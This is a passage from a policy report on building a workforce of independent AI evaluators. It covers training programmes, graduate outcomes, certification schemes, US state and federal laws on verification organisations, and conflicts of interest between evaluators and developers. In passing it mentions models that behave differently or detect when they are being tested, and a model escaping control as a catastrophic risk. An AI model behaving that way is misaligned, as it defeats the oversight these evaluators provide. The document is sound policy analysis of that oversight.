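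AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) listed the cohort as "30+" people in the capstone week. Some of the original 40 may have dropped out or been unable to travel, but "30+" could also loosely mean nearly 40. A completion rate would be more useful than either number.

The organisers called the course a pilot and hoped to turn it into a full master's degree in the following academic year. ValgrAI invites readers of its site to join "the next cohort" but gives no date for it. Hernández-Orallo writes on his own site, which already lists his appointment to the EU panel, that he is running the programme, but he doesn't mention a second cohort or a master's degree. There is clearly demand, but a university has to approve a new degree and find people to teach it, and the best teachers already have full-time jobs testing models.

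It is too early to know how the programme has affected its graduates' careers. Mason-Williams was still a doctoral student in September 2026, four months after the capstone week. The course may well improve his research, but he had not joined the pool of full-time evaluators by then. If many of the other graduates were also partway through a degree, most of the effect on the workforce would come years later.

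### Where graduates go

MATS publishes more about its graduates than the other programmes described here. In its call for applications, it claims that 80% of the people who left MATS before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. One of those start-ups is Apollo Research. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says in an advertisement for MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme, though he is also a MATS mentor and so not impartial. But a single founder can create jobs for many other evaluators, which a survey that counts each graduate once would miss.

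An earlier survey shows how uncertain the 80% figure could be. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), a report for MATS, found that 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment or control, including as independent researchers. The 72 respondents made up 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, which implies about 157 alumni. If none of the non-respondents worked in the field, the true share would be 36%. If all of them did, it would be 90%. The true share is probably in the upper half of that range, since some non-respondents must have been in the field, but successful graduates have more reason to answer a survey.

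Another 123 alumni answered a survey in the third quarter of 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that these respondents were also disproportionately successful or engaged, and that their opinions about how much MATS helped them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

None of these percentages shows how many graduates became independent evaluators, because "AI safety" could mean a job at a government institute, a non-profit evaluator, a university or OpenAI. MATS has more detailed figures for fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024. Within five months, 61% worked full-time on AI safety. A third did independent research, 22% were studying for a doctorate, and only 6% worked at technical safety organisations. In December 2024, 17% had not found a job. These percentages are all consistent with a group of 18 people, in which 6% would be one person.

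Critics worry that programmes like these mostly train staff for AI developers. Most fellows in the 2024 extension group wanted to join a frontier developer, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. It does name two alumni of earlier cohorts working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. One of them also worked on alignment. Two people out of more than 150 is a small number, though not every graduate replied, and developers have expanded greatly since. Fellows' ambitions suggest that more of them would now take such jobs if offered them.

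The organisers of the Valencia programme do not regard it as a failure when graduates join AI developers. ValgrAI lists research labs and industry alongside government agencies as places that need its graduates' skills. Developers do most of the world's model evaluation, so everyone benefits if they do it well. But a government that wants more independent evaluators should not count graduates who join Anthropic, and it needs programmes to report what types of employer their graduates join.

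Selective admissions make the results even harder to interpret. Programmes that accept fewer than one applicant in ten choose people who are already talented and motivated, many of whom would have found work in the field anyway. The organisers of the Valencia course could learn more by tracking the 40 applicants who came closest to winning a place. If those applicants were as likely as the participants to be working as evaluators two years later, the course would have added little to the workforce. A cheaper check would be to give participants a faulty evaluation before and after the course and count how many of the faults they find.

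### Training more people or keeping them

The growth of the evaluator pool depends heavily on how many trained people stay. In a hypothetical pool of 200 independent evaluators, a quarter supervise two trainees each every year, and half of those 100 trainees stay in independent evaluation, adding 50 people. If 15% of the original 200 leave, the pool has a net gain of 20 people, or 10%. If only 5% leave, the net gain doubles to 40 people, or 20%.

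| Change to the example | Trainees | Join | Leave | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 100 | 50 | 30 | 10% |
| 5% of the pool leaves | 100 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 30% of trainees stay | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| 35% of the pool supervises | 140 | 70 | 30 | 20% |
| 10% of the pool supervises | 40 | 20 | 30 | −5% |

More training could achieve the same growth as better retention, but it would need 70 evaluators as supervisors instead of 50. Supervision takes time away from testing. If each trainee needs a tenth of a supervisor's working week, 100 trainees take up the time of ten full-time evaluators, and 140 take up the time of 14.

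At 10% a year, the pool would grow from 200 to about 320 people in five years. At 20%, it would reach about 500. Both projections require enough funded jobs for everyone, which training programmes cannot guarantee. Some extension fellows had no work in December 2024, despite their training.

These rates are guesses, and the share of trainees who stay is the least certain. A government could get a much better estimate by making its training grants conditional on a short report two years later, listing how many graduates work for government institutes, independent evaluators, universities and developers. It could also reduce departures by addressing the reasons people leave, which a new course would not do. Some want higher pay, and others may want better access to models or a contract that lasts longer than a year.

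### Dependence on a few funders

Coefficient Giving has funded ARENA, ERA, the Valencia programme and MATS. Its support has made this training possible when governments paid for little of it, and it lets people attend who could not have afforded a fee or three months without income. But if the foundation changed its priorities, several of the main routes into evaluation could shrink at once. ARENA and ERA have each received grants in consecutive years, so organisers may have to plan without knowing whether they can run the next cohort.

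A shared funder can also influence what people learn. Coefficient Giving made the ARENA and ERA grants from a programme for reducing global catastrophic risks. Regulators also need people who can tell whether a hiring tool discriminates, and few of these programmes would train them. The Valencia programme has gone furthest towards a broader syllabus, with a module on AI's effects on society, but its admissions favoured people with a background in machine learning, which would have disadvantaged social scientists without one.

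Turning the Valencia programme into a master's degree could reduce its dependence on philanthropy, because the university could charge fees. UPC School charges €4,450 for its 18 credits. At the same price per credit, the 15-credit diploma would cost about €3,700, and 40 students would bring in nearly €150,000 a year. A full master's degree of 60 credits would cost each student almost €15,000. Many developers would pay that for an employee, but a doctoral student or a junior official might have to turn down a place. Public scholarships for people who agree to spend a few years in government or independent evaluation would make the degree more affordable and probably improve retention.

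## How competence could be certified

A developer choosing an outside evaluator, or an official reading the evaluator's report, needs to know whether the evaluator can do the work, and a diploma shows only that they finished a course. Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Lawmakers have acted anyway, and officials in California and Connecticut now have to decide which evaluators to recognise.

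### People, organisations and methods

A claim that an evaluation is "certified" could refer to any of four things:

- Certification recognises that a person is competent, usually after training and an exam.
- Accreditation recognises that an organisation is competent to assess or certify others. A national body usually grants it, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.
- Designation is a public authority's decision that an organisation may do a stated kind of work, such as testing models for hacking abilities.
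- Validation is research showing that a method's results support the conclusions people want to draw from them.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which a certification body would test individual evaluators and an accreditor would check the certification body. An organisation would need certified staff to be designated an independent verification organisation (IVO). Bodies outside the IVOs would make all of these decisions, because an IVO that certified its own staff and methods would not be credible.

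Even a good certificate gives little information about the method its holder uses. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model would help an untrained person grow a virus in a laboratory. It hires a certified evaluator, who chooses a well-known set of multiple-choice questions about virology. She tunes her prompts on some of the questions, scores the model on the rest, reads the transcripts, and reports that it got 85% right, with the correct margin of error.

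A certified evaluator could run a test of virology questions perfectly and still misjudge how much a model would help a novice grow a virus. Growing a virus takes practical skills that the questions do not cover, such as noticing that a cell culture looks unhealthy, so a model that scored 85% could be much less useful to a novice than one that scored 60%. A second certified evaluator who repeated the test would get a similar score and could draw the same wrong conclusion.

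Researchers could find this problem by studying the test itself. They could give several models the virology questions, run a human uplift study with each model, and check whether novices do better with the higher-scoring ones. If novices do not, the government should stop using the questions for this purpose, however skilled its evaluators are.

Other fields already do something similar. Kalkar and colleagues cite US guidance on nuclear reactors, which covers comparing computer models' predictions with experimental data. They also describe "scientific foundation reviews", in which forensic scientists examine how much evidence supports a technique and where it stops working.

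Certification and validation overlap in one respect. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to show that they can recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. An evaluator with that skill would have told the government that a multiple-choice test could not answer its question, but could not have supplied a better method if nobody had validated one.

### What American lawmakers ask for

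The main American measures use different kinds of recognition, and only some of them are law.

| Measure | Kind of recognition | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Designation as an IVO | Government Operations Agency | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors | Government Operations Agency | Law; compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
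| Connecticut HB 5222 | Approval of up to five IVOs for a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Law |
| Ohio HB 628 | Voluntary IVO licence | State attorney general | Introduced in December 2025 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | IVO licence | Department of Commerce | Introduced in July 2026 |

#### California

California's governor signed both of the state's bills on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires an organisation applying to become an IVO to submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and any documents the agency needs to check its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and whether it employs or engages people with sufficient technical expertise.

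The agency still has to decide what counts as sufficient. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not require applicants to take an exam or proficiency test, but the agency could make one part of its criteria. It must also write a procedure for suspending or ending a designation and consider grounds including incompetence, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses.

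Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for would-be IVOs to be designated. In the enacted text, it is the deadline for the agency to write its application requirements, procedures and criteria, so the first designations could come later. The Illinois audit requirement also takes effect in January 2028. Unless California finishes early, developers choosing their first Illinois auditor will not have a list of designated organisations.

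SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, and their main reason to do so may be legal. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard the agency has identified is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, included a new AI standards commission and assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as state law. The final text omits the commission and the standard, and leaves an existing agency to develop the expertise it needs to judge applicants.

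AB 1405 covers more people but requires less evidence. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a frontier developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, since California requires large developers to have one and comply with it. A capability test that METR ran on its own initiative probably wouldn't count.

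Auditors must list any certifications or accreditations they hold, but they don't need to have any. They must also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards they apply and describes the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. An earlier version asked for documentation substantiating those claims and enough detail for a third party to assess whether the auditor followed recognised standards. The final version is easier to comply with but gives outsiders less to check.

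The Act requires the people on an audit to have the necessary knowledge and skills between them, which allows for teams of specialists. But licensed accountants can meet this requirement by following their profession's standards when they do assurance work. Those standards cover competence, but accountants developed them mainly for other kinds of work. A large accounting firm may therefore find registration easy even if few of its staff have ever tested a model.

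Newcomers may find the fee a bigger obstacle. The agency can charge registrants up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's cost estimate for an earlier version of the bill as $5 million to $10 million a year. If 200 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year, which a two-person firm could hardly afford. With 2,000 auditors, the annual fee would fall to between $2,500 and $5,000.

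The state says explicitly that registration is not an endorsement, so a registration number is not proof of an auditor's skill. A registry is still useful because clients can compare auditors' stated methods and anyone can report misconduct.

#### Connecticut and the federal bill

Connecticut's bill became law as *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The state will set the standards for acceptable risk, and the approved organisations will assess whether AI systems meet them. Companies whose systems pass can use the result to support their case in a civil lawsuit, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, calls Connecticut the first state to fully authorise an IVO pilot.

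With no more than five organisations to approve, officials have time to examine each one's work closely. According to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a public policy institute, the IMRP, must also evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. Its evaluation would be most valuable if it checked whether the IVOs' findings held up later, since counting the companies that volunteered would show only how popular verification is.

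The federal bill would affect frontier model evaluation much more, because it would make assessments compulsory for the very largest developers. Under the bill, an under secretary would license and oversee the IVOs, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of its two sponsors. *HR9925*, a summary by the policy-tracking service PolicyRisk, adds that the Government Accountability Office would monitor the market's capacity, so Congress could be warned if there were too few licensed evaluators.

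The quality of the licences would depend on the officials who award them. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill on this point. A small office could check that applicants had filled in their forms correctly, but it would struggle to judge whether their methods work. The bill would also stop states from passing new laws on third-party audits of frontier developers, so states could find it hard to improve on a weak federal licence. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee.

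### An international standard

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is an international standard for bodies that audit and certify companies' AI management systems. A management system consists of the policies, responsibilities and checks through which a company runs its AI work. Kalkar and colleagues list ISO/IEC 42006 among the standards officials could draw on when designating IVOs.

Management-system auditing suits some parts of AI evaluation better than others. An auditor of management systems can establish that a developer has a procedure for testing new models and that its staff follow it, which is close to what the Illinois auditors must do. But the auditor may not be able to tell whether the developer's testers elicited the model's best performance. Anyone designating organisations for hands-on model evaluation would need separate evidence that they can judge this.

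### Plans in Europe and Britain

The EU's Code of Practice already requires external evaluators to have expertise in the risk and experience of evaluating models. The AI Office tentatively scheduled an online workshop for 15 July 2026 on the qualifications and independence evaluators should have. In its call for participants, the European Commission said the experts' opinions would inform the development of requirements. The AI Office has since published a report on the workshop.

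The Commission offered places to people who had run high-quality evaluations or had a strong record of writing about AI governance, such as prominent white papers, so someone could have helped shape the qualifications without having evaluated a model. That is reasonable for questions of independence, but the people who set practical requirements should include some who have debugged an evaluation.

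The workshop did not cover members of the EU's Scientific Panel or the experts the Commission may appoint to test a model on its behalf. Separate rules apply to them. The Commission could therefore have one standard for its own evaluators and another for those developers choose.

The Code excuses developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator, so if the AI Office sets requirements that only a handful of organisations can meet, more developers will be able to use that exemption. The requirements need to exclude incompetent evaluators while still admitting most competent ones.

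Britain has chosen to develop the profession first. The government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance proposed that a consortium draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which would form the basis for a later certification or registration scheme. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, a report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and campaign groups, also prioritises a skills framework. Overseeing bodies would then regularly assess people against it. This order makes sense because nobody can write a fair exam until the field has agreed what candidates should be able to do.

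However, the British roadmap covers the whole AI assurance profession. A framework broad enough to include hiring-tool auditors will not by itself identify who can test a frontier model for hacking abilities.

### Testing evaluators on known cases

Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use, in which only the examiner knows the right answer to each case. Evaluators would have to show that they can design an evaluation, apply a method, interpret the results and recognise unsupported conclusions. The organisations running the tests would follow ISO/IEC 17043, an international standard for providers of proficiency tests.

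Cases with known answers are hard to find for AI, because nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model can do. Examiners could solve this by planting faults. One case might contain a scorer that rejects correct answers in an unusual format. In another, the model might have found the answers online, and a third might be a report whose conclusions are too strong for the ten runs behind them. Some cases should have no faults, so that a candidate can't get full marks by calling every case faulty.

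#### What 18 out of 20 means

A candidate who judges 18 of 20 such cases correctly scores 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Twenty cases are therefore too few to reliably distinguish someone who is right three times in four, which would be worrying in a safety evaluator, from someone who is almost always right.

If the pass mark is 90%, a candidate needs 18 correct answers on a 20-question test, or 90 on a 100-question test. The table shows the chance that candidates with different levels of true accuracy will pass each test.

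| True accuracy | Chance of passing with 20 cases | Chance of passing with 100 cases |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 68% | 58% |
| 95% | 92% | 99% |

About a fifth of candidates with 80% accuracy would pass the short test, while hardly any would pass the long one. Resits make the short test weaker still. With three attempts on fresh cases, such a candidate would have about a 50% chance of passing at least once.

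A single score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a candidate makes. Suppose ten of the 20 cases are faulty and ten are sound. A candidate who misses two faults scores 18, and so does one who finds every fault but rejects two sound evaluations. For a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, missing faults is probably worse. But there are only ten faulty cases, so finding eight of them gives an interval of about 49 to 94%.

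At half an hour a case, a test of 20 cases takes ten hours and a test of 100 takes 50. Half an hour is realistic only for small tasks, such as finding a fault in a transcript or a piece of code. A full set of automated tests takes far longer, so nobody could do 20 of them as an exam. Examiners might combine many short cases with one complete evaluation, which they would mark in detail. The complete evaluation would show more of the candidate's judgement, but its mark would depend partly on the examiner.

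#### Hidden tests

Evaluators, like the models they test, may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest including some of the cases in routine work where feasible, without telling the evaluators which ones they are. This would show whether people who do well in an exam are just as careful in their everyday work.

Disguising a test as a whole evaluation would be hard, because it would take a convincing client and a model that the evaluators did not recognise, and there are only a few frontier developers. Hiding a smaller test in real work is more practical. With the employer's help, an examiner could add a transcript with a planted fault to a batch that an evaluator is already checking. The evaluator would have to report the fault before the firm published its results, and someone would have to remove the planted transcript from the data.

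If each evaluator received four hidden cases a year, it would take five years for one person to complete 20, and the methods might have changed by then. At that rate, a firm with ten evaluators would complete 40 in one year. Hidden tests are therefore better for checking an organisation than for certifying one person, and the results could count towards the organisation's designation.

### Who should award certificates

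Groves and colleagues interviewed people in AI assurance in 2025 and found support for certification but disagreement over who should provide it. Developers know the most about their models, but if they certified evaluators, they would be choosing who is fit to check their own models. A university can examine its own students, though its diploma may show only what they knew when they graduated.

In older fields, professional associations often certify competence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential modelled on one from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a non-profit that certifies people in AI governance. IAPP privacy certificates have to be renewed every two years, and a similar rule would help evaluators keep up with new methods. But the IAPP's exams are multiple-choice, and someone can know the principles of good evaluation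 without being able to find a fault in a scorer. A credential for evaluators would also need a practical test.

An association can also act when a member does bad work. Partnership on AI recommends public lists of members, a route for complaints and whistleblowers, peer review, and published disciplinary outcomes. Members who break the rules could lose their registration. Complaints and reviews of finished work also provide evidence of how members perform after passing an exam, which tests them on only one day.

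Any of these arrangements would be awkward because the field is small. The people best able to write and mark the exam are working evaluators, so they would often be examining colleagues and competitors. Forensic scientists, statisticians and computer-security specialists have less at stake in who passes, so they could help run the exam. Examiners could also remove candidates' names from written work before marking it.

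A government could run the exam itself, but it would need the same scarce experts. It may do better to set the minimum requirements, pay for the first set of test cases, and have an accreditor check whichever organisation runs the scheme. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the accreditor doesn't have to be a government body either. ABET, the American accreditor of engineering and computing degrees, is a non-profit that uses expert reviewers, published criteria and an appeals procedure.

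### Whether to start now

The case for early certificates is that buyers already have to choose between evaluators. A developer with 20 business days to find a qualified evaluator cannot examine every applicant's past work. If applicants have no certificates, it will probably pick an organisation it has heard of. Evaluators and developers' staff often know one another, so choosing by reputation favours people already in their networks. A biologist in Lisbon who had passed a hard practical exam would have evidence of competence to show a developer in San Francisco.

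Certificates would reach the market even if a demanding one were delayed. Under AB 1405, auditors will list the certifications they hold, and the state will publish the list. This gives training companies a reason to sell certificates before 2029, whether or not those certificates measure anything. Introducing a demanding certificate early would at least give buyers a basis for comparison.

The case for waiting is that an exam can preserve bad methods. Teachers would teach what the exam covers, and an evaluator who used a better method might lose marks. Benchmarks also become saturated as models improve, so a syllabus built around popular ones would soon need rewriting. Some people Groves and colleagues interviewed felt that standards already constrain assurance work in practice. Some also worried that certification might not make practice consistent enough to improve it.

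Early rules may also shut out the newcomers that certificates are meant to help. If candidates needed three years of experience testing frontier models, almost all would come from developers, government institutes and a few non-profits. High fees would have a similar effect, as would compulsory professional insurance, which Partnership on AI recommends once the insurance market is mature enough. A small firm may need the certificate to find clients, but it can meet such conditions only after it has found them.

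In 2024, UK AISI said that the science was too young to certify an AI system as safe. That does not rule out certifying the people who evaluate these systems. A doctor can be competent even though some illnesses have no reliable test, partly because a competent doctor knows when a test is unreliable. But the statement does limit what an evaluator's certificate should guarantee. If nobody can prove that a model is safe, a certified evaluator can't either, though the public may assume otherwise.

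Some skills are stable enough to test in an exam now, including choosing a sample size, keeping the questions used for tuning separate from those used for scoring, and finding faults in transcripts. International guidance on automated tests already covers much of this. Other skills, such as judging whether a model has detected that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention it, depend on unsettled research. An exam on that skill would mostly measure whether candidates agreed with the examiners.

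Groves and colleagues recommend certificates made up of modular "tracks", which would let the field start with the stable skills. A candidate might take a common module on design and statistics, then another on cybersecurity or biological uplift studies. When a method became obsolete, the organisers could replace only the affected module. Specialists would also not have to pass exams on subjects they never work on.

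Modules cost more to run. Six modules, each with 20 new cases a year, would need 120 cases in total. If each case took an expert two days to write and check, that would be 240 days of work, slightly more than one full-time evaluator can do in a year. With 300 evaluators taking two modules each and renewing every two years, each module would have about 50 candidates a year. The modules would probably need a subsidy at first. Kalkar and colleagues suggest paying for training and proficiency tests, among other things, from a fund that AI companies would have to support.

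Designation can develop gradually too. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that an authority begin with what it can check today: technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field, and documented quality management. A small firm could meet the last requirement with detailed protocols instead of a compliance department. As researchers validated methods, using them would become a condition of designation. Each designation would cover only stated kinds of work, so an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not use that approval to test models' hacking abilities.

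The authority would keep checking organisations after designating them. It would review a random selection of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that had drawn credible complaints. If an evaluator's conclusions lacked support, the organisation would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense. An organisation with serious or repeated failures would have to stop new work and could lose its designation. These reviews can catch a certified evaluator who has chosen the wrong test, if the reviewers check whether the method suited the question.

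Supporters of the FRONTIER Act offer a similar reply on timing. Fathom argues, in a statement republished by the investment platform Webull, that the bill does not fix a single testing method in law. Competing IVOs could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unsound. Ohio's bill would go further and allow a licence to be revoked when an IVO's methods become obsolete. Both bills avoid fixing today's methods in law, but they rely on officials noticing poor work. For rare catastrophic risks, years could pass before events showed that an evaluator had been wrong, so regulators would need planted faults and reviews of finished work to find out sooner.

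On balance, a voluntary certificate in the stable skills seems worth starting now, while a compulsory one would be premature. The voluntary scheme's organisers should test whether it works, which they could do by giving the same hidden cases to certified and uncertified evaluators with similar experience and comparing how many faults each group finds. If certified evaluators found no more faults than the others, buyers would have no reason to prefer them.

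## Independence and authority in a small field

A competent evaluator can still be the wrong person to judge a model. She may own shares in the company that built it, hope for a job there, or need its permission to test the next one. Even without these ties, she may overlook the same dangers as the developer's staff because she learned the subject in the same circles. Recruiting more evaluators spreads the work, but it adds independent judgement only if the newcomers differ from the people already in the field.

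In the earlier example, two teams each had a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If five such teams made unrelated mistakes, all five would miss it about once in 400 cases. But half of that 30% might come from an assumption that every team shares, such as a belief that attackers would never work in a certain way. Two teams would then both miss the ability about 18% of the time, and five teams, or even a hundred, would all miss it about 15% of the time.

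### Money and careers

Financial ties are the easiest to see. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's register of AI auditors, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. Investors then relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk. An AI developer can also take its next model to a more lenient evaluator, and the current evaluator knows this while writing the report.

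Refusing fees solves only part of the problem. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of some computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

Donations can also raise doubts about an evaluator's independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum have close links to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which has put a lot of money into AI safety. A donor with a large stake in an AI company could lose money when an evaluator publishes a damning report. Sharing a donor does not prove that anyone changed a result, but readers need to know about the donor's stake to take it into account.

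Bak-Coleman also describes a revolving door between these organisations and industry. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

Past jobs and hopes of future jobs create different problems for an evaluator's independence. A former OpenAI employee may judge the company more leniently than an outsider would, or much more harshly. An evaluator who wants to work there has a clearer reason to be lenient.

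Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are personal. METR disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff. It added that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff.

Closeness to developers also gives evaluators much of their expertise. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need people with expertise, which probably means "their careers have crossed" with those of company staff. Someone who has helped train a frontier model knows which settings hide its abilities and which of the company's explanations sound wrong. In a field of a few hundred people, a rule against all past contact with developers would exclude many of the best evaluators.

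The need for expertise justifies hiring an AI developer's former employee, but not letting her keep her shares in the company. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills an evaluation needs against possible bias. Because METR is judging its own staff, an outside body should at least be able to check its decisions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before people move from a developer to an auditor or from an auditor to a developer. Broader rules would exclude more evaluators. If 40 people in a pool of 200 evaluators had left a developer within the past two years, ten from each of four companies, a two-year ban on all evaluation work would remove all 40. A ban on evaluating only their former employers would remove ten from an evaluation of any one of those companies.

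Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a developer would do more to remove the incentive to be lenient. But it would also make evaluation less attractive to people who see it as a step towards a better-paid job, and governments already struggle to recruit them.

### Access as leverage

A developer can influence an evaluator without paying them, because it decides who sees its unreleased models and for how long. According to the disclosure that NPR describes, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but ended up with only four days.

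Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, says the companies have all the bargaining power. An evaluator who complains may not be invited back, so the developer can discourage criticism without making a threat.

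Not every organisation depends on official relationships with developers. In a LessWrong discussion of the post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter speaking for Redwood Research writes that losing these relationships would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. An organisation that can do useful work with public models can be blunter, but without earlier access it may learn about a dangerous ability only after release. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025), a summary of a talk by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes this as a general pattern in which each approach to assessment trades access for credibility.

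### Shared ideas about risk

An evaluator with no money, job or access at stake may still ask the questions that developers would ask. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva warn that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Kalkar and colleagues quote the essay's description of "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and frontier companies' staff, and "similar schools of thought" about AI's risks. Using a word from the same essay, they warn of an ideological "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny.

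They see the same narrowing in policy proposals. Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill that, they say, would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and be capable of killing 50 or more people or causing $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who defined serious risk by that threshold would have little reason to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers with eating disorders.

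The focus on catastrophes is defensible because few people can test for them, while discrimination law already covers biased hiring and courts can compensate individual victims. Evaluators and developers may also agree about the risks because both have looked at the evidence. But if they are wrong, more evaluators from the same circles are unlikely to notice.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that forensic scientists had to develop safeguards against bias because neither expertise nor honesty makes anyone immune to it. They also admit that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify than financial ones. To test whether evaluators think like developers, researchers could give current evaluators, developers' staff and specialists from other fields the same description of a new model, and ask each person to list the five tests they would run first. If the evaluators'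 lists closely matched those of developers' staff and differed from the other specialists' lists, the worry about a monoculture would have better support.

### What AEF-1 asks for

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets out minimum operating conditions for an independent evaluation. Its first version dates from December 2025, and several evaluation organisations have adopted it voluntarily. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its main conditions:

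- Access: evaluators can at least send the model open-ended queries, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
- Computing power: they have enough to explore the model and repeat their tests.
- Time: they have long enough for a thorough assessment. The standard says that this often means at least 20 business days.
- Autonomy: they decide the scope and methods of the evaluation and how to present the results.

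The autonomy condition bears most directly on publication. An evaluator who controls the methods but must let the developer rewrite the conclusions is not independent in any useful sense.

AEF-1 also covers conflicts of interest. Evaluators answer a list of questions about their ties and the conditions of the test. Anyone who directly owns shares in the company being evaluated, or whose immediate family does, should not take part. Kalkar and colleagues praise this rule but draw on accounting for a further safeguard on pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, because that work could pay more than the audit.

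The SecureBio disclosure shows both the value of AEF-1 and its main weakness. Readers could see that SecureBio had four business days, while the standard recommends at least 20. But AEF-1 is a voluntary code for evaluators, so it could not force the developer to allow more time.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists what he regards as loopholes in the conflict-of-interest rules. In his reading, the check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the rules allow a rival AI company to control an evaluator that discloses the ownership. They also allow donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, he argues, and are too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. His extreme example is a man who gives his sister his shares in an AI company, sets up an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity,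 and receives a lucrative job offer from the company during the evaluation.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Evaluators could declare any job offer or application from the past year and withdraw from work on the company involved. Donors' stakes are harder to declare because a small charity may not know what its donors own, but it could ask the largest ones. The most serious gap on Bak-Coleman's list is the developer's control over future access, which no declaration by the evaluator can remove.

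### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, and his company made a similar commitment. Later that month the leading American developers signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

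Embedding evaluators in AI companies could solve several problems that short external tests cannot. With access like an employee's, an evaluator could examine a model during training, talk to the people responsible for it, and look at systems that the company uses only internally. She would also have months instead of days. Bak-Coleman compares this to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but those inspectors work for the regulator, whereas a developer chooses its embedded evaluators and agrees the terms with them.

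Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. According to NPR, neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture only referred NPR to the press releases.

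Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's approval, and it is outside the small circle of AI safety organisations, so its staff may bring different ideas. But it has a commercial reason to want businesses to trust Anthropic's models. Accenture probably has fewer social ties to developers than a non-profit such as METR, but a larger financial tie.

#### The dispute over publication

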